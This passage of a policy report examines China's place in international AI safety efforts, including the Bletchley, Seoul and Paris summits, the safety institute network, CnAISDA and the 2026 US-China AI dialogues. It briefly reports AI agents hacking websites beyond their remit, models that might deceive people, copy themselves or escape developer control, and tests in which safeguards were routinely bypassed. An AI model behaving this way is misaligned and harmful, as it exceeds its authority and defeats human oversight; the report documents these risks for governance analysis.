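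The phrase "internationally inclusive" gives only modest support to the argument that China was promised a place in the later Network of AI safety institutes. The signatories were writing about scientific research in general, and they expected it to include "plurilateral and bilateral" work, meaning work among some countries and not others. China is also not the only signatory outside the Network. All ten members signed at Bletchley, but 14 of the 29 signatories, including India and Brazil, are not members either directly or through the European Union. Still, most people would not call a network without China, India or Brazil internationally inclusive.

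The declaration also commits China to little and contains almost nothing that an outsider could check, so it is hard to test Truss's prediction that China would ignore whatever it agreed to.

Accounts of the second day are less clear. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or group photograph, and Britain did not list China among the participants. But the next day his ministry announced that he had attended the ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. A commentary published that month, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), also reports that he attended the closed-door meetings.

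Britain would not discuss which countries had attended. Dowden had told Bloomberg TV on the first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some of the sessions. Reuters gave other possible explanations: Britain may have wanted to show a united front, and Wu was junior to the others in the room, who included the American vice president. China also did not back the agreement from the meeting, and its ministry declined to say why. It is unclear whether anyone had asked China to join.

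That agreement on testing AI models has probably mattered more to China's later position than the declaration. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies recognised the need to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. The governments planned to develop common methods, exchange staff and share results where they could do so securely. They also planned to work, as appropriate, with other governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities".

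Six months later, the same ten countries and the European Union, and no others, endorsed the Seoul Statement, the Network's founding text. So China was already outside this group by 2 November 2023, more than a year before it announced its own counterpart to an AI safety institute. The text allowed for cooperation with further countries, and Kenya has since joined the Network.

Sunak described the split openly in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He said that all the countries present had signed the declaration and agreed to a shared scientific report, while "like-minded governments" and companies would work together on testing.

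### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and it was divided in a similar way. On the first day, leaders met by video without China and endorsed the Seoul Statement. Landi (2024), in *Safety institutes to form ‘international network’ to boost AI research and tests*, called China's absence notable. The organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting on the second day, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists China and Tencent as participants in the ministers' sessions.

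At the end of that meeting, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as models that could meaningfully help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The Independent reported that China joined the discussions but did not sign. Of the 29 Bletchley signatories, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the list in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

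China gave no public reason for its decision. The subject alone does not explain it, since two months earlier in Beijing, Chinese scientists had signed the IDAIS statement, which sets red lines for much the same dangers. Perhaps the government did not want to commit itself to thresholds that others would define, or objected to joining one half of a summit after missing the other. Britain said it looked forward to continued engagement.

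Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, went further than its government by joining the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. The signatories promised to publish frameworks showing how they would measure the risks of their models. According to the UK government, they also promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Tencent sent representatives to Seoul but was not one of the 16. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists companies that joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds.

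China was not a member of the Network when it first met in San Francisco that November. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that studies Chinese technology policy. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or China had been slow to set up an institute.

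China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit of February 2025 and joined about 60 other signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, which had brought China into the summits. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes how Chinese institutions also used the occasion to launch CnAISDA. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, told a side event that governance of AI safety should rise above geopolitical interference, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

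China's signature in Paris is weaker evidence of interest in severe risks than its signature at Bletchley. French officials told CSIS before the summit that safety would be only one of five topics. The final statement was mostly about access, sustainability and work, which a government could support without holding any view on whether a model might escape human control.

India hosted the fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which is voluntary and gives more attention to spreading the benefits of AI than to preventing catastrophes. The summits' declarations have become easier for all countries to sign as they have moved away from that original concern with catastrophes.

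The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, returned to that subject with far fewer governments. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. Neither China nor the United States signed, so the newest promise to share incident alerts does not include the governments of the two countries that build most of the strongest models. Because only six countries signed, China's absence is little evidence of its attitude to safety.

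### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report agreed at Bletchley has kept China involved more steadily than the summits have. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it and provided the secretariat. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at the summit agreed to support a review of existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The writers would identify where more research was needed, but would not run new experiments or recommend policies.

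Each country could nominate someone to the report's expert advisory panel, who would comment on drafts on the country's behalf. China's nominee for the first full edition, published in January 2025, was Zeng Yi, who has also signed IDAIS statements. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, the two Chinese founders of IDAIS, were senior advisers, a role in which they commented as individual scientists. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

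Sunak said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the idea. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas the AI report's independent writers had full discretion over its content. China's nomination of an adviser therefore shows that it considers the exercise worth joining, not that it has accepted any particular finding. Not needing government approval probably makes the report quicker to write and franker, but it also makes the report easier for a government to ignore.

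The second edition appeared in February 2026. Xu (2026) reports in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, that more than 100 experts contributed and that over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, had nominated or supported them. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, said the report was originally meant to build a shared evidence base when policymakers agreed on few of the technical facts. He thought the writers now had much more evidence, including more evaluations and concrete cases of AI's effects.

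The report also covers Chinese AI. It counts Chinese developers as the source of 24.2 per cent of the world's notable models in 2024. Open-weight models, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, had in some cases narrowed the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year. The report also warned that users can remove the safeguards of open-weight models more easily. A review of frontier risks that left out Chinese models and research would now miss a good part of the evidence.

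### Singapore, the United Nations and AIR Net

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to try to agree on what AI safety researchers should study next. They published the result as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, 2025). Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were among the lead authors, alongside Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark. Other contributors from China included Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Brian Tse and Minlie Huang, a Tsinghua researcher who works on language models.

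The paper sorts research into three areas. Assessment measures what a system can do and how much harm it might cause. Development aims to build systems that behave as their designers intend. Control involves monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong. Together, the three are meant to provide defence in depth, so a failure in one area should not be enough to cause a disaster. For example, if a test misses a dangerous ability, monitoring might still catch somebody using it.

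The consensus also identifies research that rivals could share without giving away much of an advantage. It compares this with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. The comparison works well for some subjects, such as how to report an incident, but less well for assessment, because a method that gets a model to show its most dangerous abilities may also teach someone how to use them. The consensus does not commit anyone to fund the research or carry it out jointly.

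China has a stronger position at the United Nations, and the United States has a weaker one. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. China has two members, the most any country may have: Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are also on the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, but the doubts about the independence of the Chinese scientists in the unofficial dialogues also apply to Song and Wang.

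The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, praised the panel's breadth and proposed linking it with the Network, so that scientists from more countries could help decide what to measure and how. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, and helped lead a session in Geneva, so she had a stake in the UN process. Her proposal would give Chinese scientists an indirect say in the Network's methods without making China a member, and Washington might resist it for that reason.

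The International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) is smaller, and its members are mostly Chinese. Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh launched it as co-chairs in 2025. Its parent is the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which is tied to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and partnerships abroad. AIR Net's members plan to meet regularly on selected topics and write scientific reports together, according to the network's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025).

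Of AIR Net's 30 expert members, 22 work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, including Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at CAICT, the state think tank. The other eight include academics from Germany, Brazil and Russia. Sumaya Nur Adan and Renan Araujo, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on key questions for the Network, are also members. AIR Net therefore puts people who have studied the Network closely in regular contact with Chinese researchers.

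AIR Net has little to show in public so far. In their founding statement, the co-chairs urged researchers to think long term, report ethical risks promptly, advise governments and help the public understand AI. Hardly anyone would disagree with these aims, and the statement contains no research plan or proposal for testing a model. An opening statement is not a fair basis for judging a network, but for now AIR Net is better evidence that British and Chinese academics want to work together than of what they can produce.

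### Summarising evidence and running tests

Chinese scientists have taken part in all of these efforts to describe the risks or set research priorities, but China has had no formal part in the Network's joint tests.

A summary report draws mainly on published papers. If advisers from two countries disagree about a finding, the report can include both views. Nobody has to supply a model, reveal an unpublished method or accept a verdict on a particular company's product. That is why a report can include experts from governments that trust each other very little.

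Testers who want comparable results need much more from one another. They must have access to the same version of a model, which may require the developer's consent. They must also agree on every detail of the evaluation and share enough about their methods to find out why their results differ. When the tests concern cyberattacks or biological weapons, some of that material is itself dangerous.

Chinese and British experts could agree from published studies, for example, that some AI models help novices with some steps of laboratory work on a dangerous virus. To test together how much a new model helps, they would have to share a detailed list of the steps and the places where novices usually fail. The result could delay the model's release, and the developer's home government might not welcome foreigners helping to produce it.

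The governments that made the testing agreement at Bletchley planned to share test results, where it was safe, with other countries "where the frontier AI model will be deployed". OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, whereas anyone in Britain or Japan can download DeepSeek's. If the same rule applied to China, China would have a weak claim to test results on the leading American models, while the Network's members would have a strong claim to Chinese testers' results on Chinese models.

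## Has talking changed what governments do?

The clearest effect of international talks on Chinese policy seems to be the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. There is only circumstantial evidence that unofficial dialogues influenced the promise the American and Chinese presidents made about nuclear weapons in 2024. The evidence is weaker still for the official AI talks that the two governments resumed in September 2026, which have so far produced few written commitments.

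Talks could influence governments in several ways. A participant whom ministers already trust may argue at home for an idea from the talks, which should then show up in that country's institutions. Experts may work out a proposal in enough detail for officials to use at a summit, and its wording should then appear in official texts. People who have met for years may also know whom to call when something goes wrong, but this is harder to study because the public may never hear of a crisis that a phone call prevented.

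The influence of dialogues is also easy to overstate, because governments and scientists read the same news. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials in both countries became more worried after Anthropic's Mythos model showed new hacking abilities in April 2026. If a government acts on a risk some months after experts discussed it, the cause may be the discussion, a new model's abilities, or an adviser who would have raised the subject anyway.

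### How China came to have a safety body

The fullest study of such influence is the Carnegie Endowment's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. It found that Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risks began within China, where some technical experts had worried about them since at least the late 2010s. In 2021, an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, called for AI to remain under human control at all times. But Chinese regulators were then mainly interested in "content security", which meant keeping AI output within the Party's limits on political speech.

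Events abroad gave AI safety more standing in China in 2023. In May, Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The first IDAIS statement and the Bletchley summit followed in the autumn. Singer and colleagues argue that the presence of senior Chinese figures in these forums made AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one ranked below economic growth. Chinese advisers also now had the new British and American institutes as models to copy.

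At a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2024, Max Tegmark of MIT commented on the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm. A month later, at a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, the Party leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, so the leaders may not have had catastrophic risks in mind.

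Several groups then competed to become the national institute, and websites claiming to represent it appeared. At the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA launched in Paris five months later with a Chinese name that literally translates to the same phrase.

There is fairly strong evidence that the idea of an institute came from abroad. The organisers described CnAISDA as China's version of an AI safety institute, and Singer and colleagues found no sign that China would create one until the Beijing conference, seven months after Bletchley. By then, three of the people they credit with building CnAISDA, Andrew Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, had signed IDAIS statements.

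The influence of the unofficial dialogues is harder to judge. Chinese officials learned of the first two institutes at Bletchley, an official event, and ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by the time of the Paris summit, so the officials would have known about them even if IDAIS had never met. The dialogues probably contributed people more than information. By 2024, China had several eminent advisers who knew the foreign debate well and wanted to take part in it.

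Singer and colleagues also think that Beijing backed CnAISDA primarily to gain a part in global discussions of AI, rather than out of concern about safety. In mid-2025 they saw few signs that CnAISDA would test models itself, and noted that its founders had yet to turn their international work into strict safety testing of Chinese models. On this evidence, foreign contact helped create a Chinese organisation for international dialogue. But Singer and colleagues saw a hint in a speech by President Xi that CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

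Carnegie is not a neutral observer. Its president signed the Venice statement of IDAIS, and Oliver Guest co-wrote both the study and the 2023 advice on running AI dialogues. But the study plainly describes the weaknesses of what the Chinese advisers achieved, which lends credibility to its claim that they achieved something.

### The promise on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control. Experts in the Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue had by then discussed AI and national security for about five years. Singer and colleagues cite *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, an article that Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, published at Brookings in April 2024. The two governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva a month later.

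The experts' talks may have helped bring about the agreement, but the same sequence could have occurred if both governments simply wanted an agreement that required little of them. The United States had already adopted the same rule for its nuclear forces in 2022. Chinese leaders presumably did not want a machine to start a nuclear war either. As far as outsiders can tell, neither side gave up a weapon or changed a plan.

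Stronger evidence of influence would be a draft that passed from the experts to the negotiators, or a negotiator's account of having used one. Without either, it is unclear whether the dialogues supplied the wording or only showed each government that the other would accept a sentence both already believed. Even the latter would have been useful, because officials are reluctant to propose something at a summit that the other side might refuse.

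### The official talks

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 ended without a joint statement, and the US and China held no second round for more than two years, during which Donald Trump replaced Biden. Official talks between the two countries have sometimes turned into "energetic airings of grievances", according to Kimmel, the former diplomat who polled participants in official and unofficial talks. The unofficial dialogues continued between the official rounds, as their supporters say they can when official talks lapse.

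Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI. The next meeting took place in September during a round of trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

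AI returned to the official agenda through tariff negotiators. Neither China's science ministry, which had represented the country at Bletchley, nor the American institute that tests AI models led the talks. Bessent and He already had a working relationship, and their presidents wanted to show progress at a summit. That relationship and the presidents' aim probably explain the timing better than anything the scientists had written, although the scientists may have influenced what the officials thought was worth discussing.

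During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

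#### The incident channel

A quick message through a channel that the American and Chinese governments both trust might help keep an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. The American company OpenAI acknowledged a recent accident in which its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

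Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

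The definition matters because a warning may embarrass the government that sends it. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing would have to admit this, probably before it knew all the facts. It would be tempted to wait, as Washington would be if the agent were American. A precise definition would make waiting harder to justify.

#### Testing before release

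On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He warned against illusions about their differences and expected them to keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

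This resembles the IDAIS scientists' request in London, seven months earlier, for more model evaluation and information sharing, but the resemblance is too general to prove much. American and British officials had worked on pre-release testing since 2023, and Bessent could have got the idea from them or from the companies. The plans he described did not include the scientists' more distinctive proposals, such as a legal compact and capability levels that would trigger a delay.

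Outsiders still suggest agendas. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese financial news site Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If officials did discuss this, it would be hard to tell whether they had followed Abiri, Bessent or the scientists.

#### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On Bessent's account, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear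 weapons.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The presidents may have agreed on what Bessent described, and China may have preferred not to publish it. Or they may have exchanged general remarks that Bessent made sound more definite.

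The American government has not explained how much human involvement would be enough, such as whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone specified which decisions people must make. He also saw a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and wanted experts to develop them in advance. Track-two groups could do that work, since it requires no secret information and officials seldom have the time.

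Trump announced separately on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He gave no details of the guardrails or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His tone changed after a growing number of technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. These domestic problems explain the change at least as well as persuasion by the Chinese or by scientists.

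It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), so the leaders' meeting may have replaced that round. But Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. Five days after the presidents met, Caixin still described the next dialogue as due in November.

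As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or published any result from it. China announces routine meetings quickly. When a working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the Commerce Ministry reported it the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). A postponement therefore seems more likely than a quiet meeting. United Daily News had given the original deadline as the fourth quarter, so a December session would still meet it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

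### The record of failed channels

Sceptics point to many channels between the United States and China that failed when they were needed. China pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. When Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, as well as talks on climate change, although the dispute had nothing to do with law enforcement or the climate. An AI dialogue could also be suspended over an unrelated dispute, even if both sides found it useful.

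The closest precedent for the incident channel is also discouraging. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' emergency phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could also go unused if an incident were politically sensitive.

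The 2015 agreement on hacking failed for a different reason. The two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. To prove a breach, one side had to show what the other knew and intended, and neither trusted the other to judge intent. Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it, has a similar weakness, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or a machine made a decision in another country's military.

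Talks may sometimes be useful, despite the sceptics' examples. Military contacts have recovered since the balloon crisis. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and another on safety at sea and in the air met in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. Progress has been slow because officials in the American administration disagree, according to reporting cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

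This recovery followed an improvement in relations between the two presidents. It suggests that official channels depend heavily on the political relationship and are not a reliable way to repair it. That is a problem for the incident channel, which the two governments would need most when trust between them was low. The channel might still work better for accidents than the military telephone did during the balloon crisis. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control, both governments would want to stop it, whereas China had little to gain from discussing the balloon.

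Kimmel's poll gives some idea of which subjects might survive such crises. Four topics scored highest when he combined the ratings for value and feasibility: the help AI models might give people building chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; the risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. He thinks the topics related to weapons and non-state actors did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align.

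The official talks reflect only part of this advice. Since September, the two governments' public statements have mostly concerned incidents, testing and human control, with little about biosecurity. This weakens the claim that the unofficial dialogues have set the official agenda, since biological threats were half of what the IDAIS scientists discussed in London. But it may be too early to tell, because the governments have published so little.

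Kimmel suggests starting with a working group on one or two subjects, which would first exchange information that is easy to share and attempt more later. He also wants Washington to ask companies, scientists and safety organisations for public comments on the agenda, as it did before setting up the US-China Board of Trade. Outside experts could then put proposals to officials publicly, and researchers could later compare those proposals with what the governments did.

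He is more doubtful about ambitious schemes, such as a proposal for the two countries to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. China may see such schemes as a covert way to contain its rise, and it has hesitated to offer the openness that arms control requires. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", in comments carried by The Straits Times.

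Some former American officials think talks are worth having even if they lead to no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking is how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going". Chow reported that Chu included China's failures and vulnerabilities among the things worth learning. Chinese participants can also learn these things about the United States. If either side treats a dialogue mainly as a source of intelligence, participants will probably speak less frankly.

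## Why is China not in the network?

No government has publicly explained why China is outside the Network. The explanation that best fits the dates is that the United States and its partners formed the Network among governments they trusted. They have admitted no new members since, and their rivalry with China gives them little reason to make it the first. China had no official counterpart to an AI safety institute in 2024, but Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA in February 2025, so this explains little of its absence since then. China's preference for the United Nations may explain why it has not pressed to join, but it does not explain why the members have not publicly offered it membership.

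### Applications, invitations and objections

There is no public sign that China has asked to join, but the Network has no application procedure, so China could have asked privately. The closest thing to a public request came from two scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that they argued at a conference in July 2024 that China should set up its own institute and take part in the growing network. Elmgren and Guest wrote the article for the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in the week of the San Francisco meeting of November 2024, and both later worked on the Carnegie study of CnAISDA.

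The organisers did not invite China to San Francisco, according to Elmgren and Guest. DigiChina reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, and that they came from institutions whose work resembles that of an AI safety institute. It gives no names, and it is unclear who invited the experts.

Two months earlier, Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, had left this possibility open. She told the Associated Press, in an interview carried in ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, that officials were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists". She also said there were risks that "we are aligned in wanting to avoid", such as the use of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, and that every country should be able to work together to prevent them. Raimondo seems to have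 been open to Chinese scientists attending, but she did not say whether she would have accepted Chinese officials or why China was outside the Network.

British ministers explained even less. When leaders endorsed the Seoul Statement in May 2024, Rishi Sunak welcomed the "international progress" it would bring. Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, said other nations had followed a British "call to arms" by founding their own institutes. Landi reported that Donelan's ministry pointed out that the Chinese government was taking part in the wider summit, but this did not explain why China was missing from the agreement.

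No member has publicly said it objected to including China. Japan opposed inviting China to the Bletchley summit, according to the Nikkei report, and Elmgren and Guest mention reports that some American officials did too. A government that did not want China at a summit consisting mostly of speeches would probably not have wanted it in a technical network either, but there is no direct evidence of this. DigiChina could not resolve the question in February 2025, and no government appears to have resolved it since.

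### The missing institute

The Network was for AI safety institutes, and in November 2024 China did not have one. DigiChina thought this had at least partly kept China from joining formally.

Rivalry within China was one reason for the delay. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body that hoped to be promoted to the national level, and other parts of the state may have been competing over the staff, location and aims of a national institute. Foreign officials would have had to guess which organisation spoke for the government. Elmgren and Guest thought this could lead officials to waste time on institutions of doubtful influence.

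But a country did not need an institute to join the Network. Raimondo's announcement of May 2024, reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, referred to "AI Safety Institutes and other government-backed scientific offices". Kenya and Australia had no institute when they were invited. China had at least one government-backed office of this kind in CAICT, the state think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Adan and colleagues noted before the San Francisco meeting that CAICT already evaluated AI models through a platform called Fangsheng. In October 2024, a month before that meeting, the British institute also met the new Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which had shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI".

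China may also have lacked an institute partly because it expected to be excluded from the network. Elmgren and Guest point out that it would have been embarrassing for Beijing to create an institute on a Western model to join a Western-led network, and then not be invited. If Chinese officials expected the United States to block them, they had less reason to create an institute.

The launch of CnAISDA in Paris in February 2025 tested this explanation. An official list of the summit's side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", and CnAISDA said on its website that it represented China in dialogue with similar institutions around the world. If the lack of an institute had been the main obstacle, the network's members could have admitted China within a year or so. But they have met at least twice since the launch, and UK AISI still listed the same ten members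 after the Seoul meeting of July 2026.

#### Does CnAISDA count?

CnAISDA's unusual form could still partly explain China's absence. The Network's mission statement refers to institutes and "government mandated offices", and DigiChina found no clear indication that CnAISDA was a formal government office. Its member institutions were all under state supervision, and some belonged to ministries, but it had not named a director and gave Tsinghua University as its main contact. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, called it a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, and said the Chinese government might not yet have decided what it wanted. The DigiChina and Geopolitechs descriptions both date from around the launch.

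A network member could therefore reasonably have asked who would answer for CnAISDA's promises. For example, if CnAISDA agreed to keep a test method confidential, would the agreement bind the ministry behind one of its institutions, or a university that belonged to it? Singapore's institute is also at a university, but the Singaporean government gave that university the job.

These doubts may have made the members hesitate over CnAISDA, but they don't explain why nobody seems to have looked for another way to include China. Beijing could have named CnAISDA, CAICT or a ministry as its representative. The members could have asked it to, but there is no public record that they did. CnAISDA's standing probably makes it harder to draft an agreement with it, but is probably a minor reason for China's absence.

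### A network that began without China

The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement, which leaders endorsed at a session that did not include China. Elmgren and Guest correctly write that Chinese representatives attended in Seoul but did not sign the statement. The available accounts give no indication that anyone asked China to sign, so the missing signature does not necessarily mean that China refused.

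A signature was not decisive in any case, since the organisers later admitted Kenya without one.

The statement's history helps explain China's later absence, because the Network has not admitted any new member since its launch. India and the United Arab Emirates are also outside it, although both have good enough relations with Washington to have joined its new pact on protecting AI technology in November 2026. If China were the only important AI power outside the Network, its absence after 2025 would be stronger evidence of a deliberate policy against it. As it is, the absence may be partly due to inertia.

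There were also practical reasons to keep the group small. CSIS warned in 2024 that a larger membership might make the Network less nimble, and that even countries with similar values might lack the expertise to contribute. It suggested that candidates first show they could contribute. That requirement would have excluded many governments, but it is a weak reason to exclude China, which has several institutions that test advanced models.

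Inertia also does not explain the original choice to leave China out. The governments at Bletchley made their agreement on testing without China, and six months later someone decided to hold the leaders' session in Seoul without it. China's absence from the Seoul Statement resulted from choices like these, so it cannot explain them.

### Security and rivalry in 2024

The reason most often suggested is that the United States and its allies did not want to share security work with a rival. Adan and colleagues expected some reluctance. They thought an institute might hold back details of how a model is built, or techniques for drawing out its full abilities, because a rival could use them to build more powerful systems. Some results would concern national security, such as how well a model can assist a cyberattack. Companies might also be less willing to hand over their models if they knew the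 results would be shared more widely.

The American institute's national security work made the problem more pressing. Just before the San Francisco meeting, it announced a taskforce with the departments of defence, energy, homeland security and health. The taskforce would study what AI meant for nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities, TIME reported. The institute chaired both the taskforce and the Network, so Chinese officials in the Network would have been working with a body that was also advising the Pentagon.

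In the same week, the American and British institutes shared preliminary results from their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards meant to stop the model from answering harmful requests. Publishing that finding did little harm because earlier research had found the same weakness in other systems, but the exact methods would have been more sensitive.

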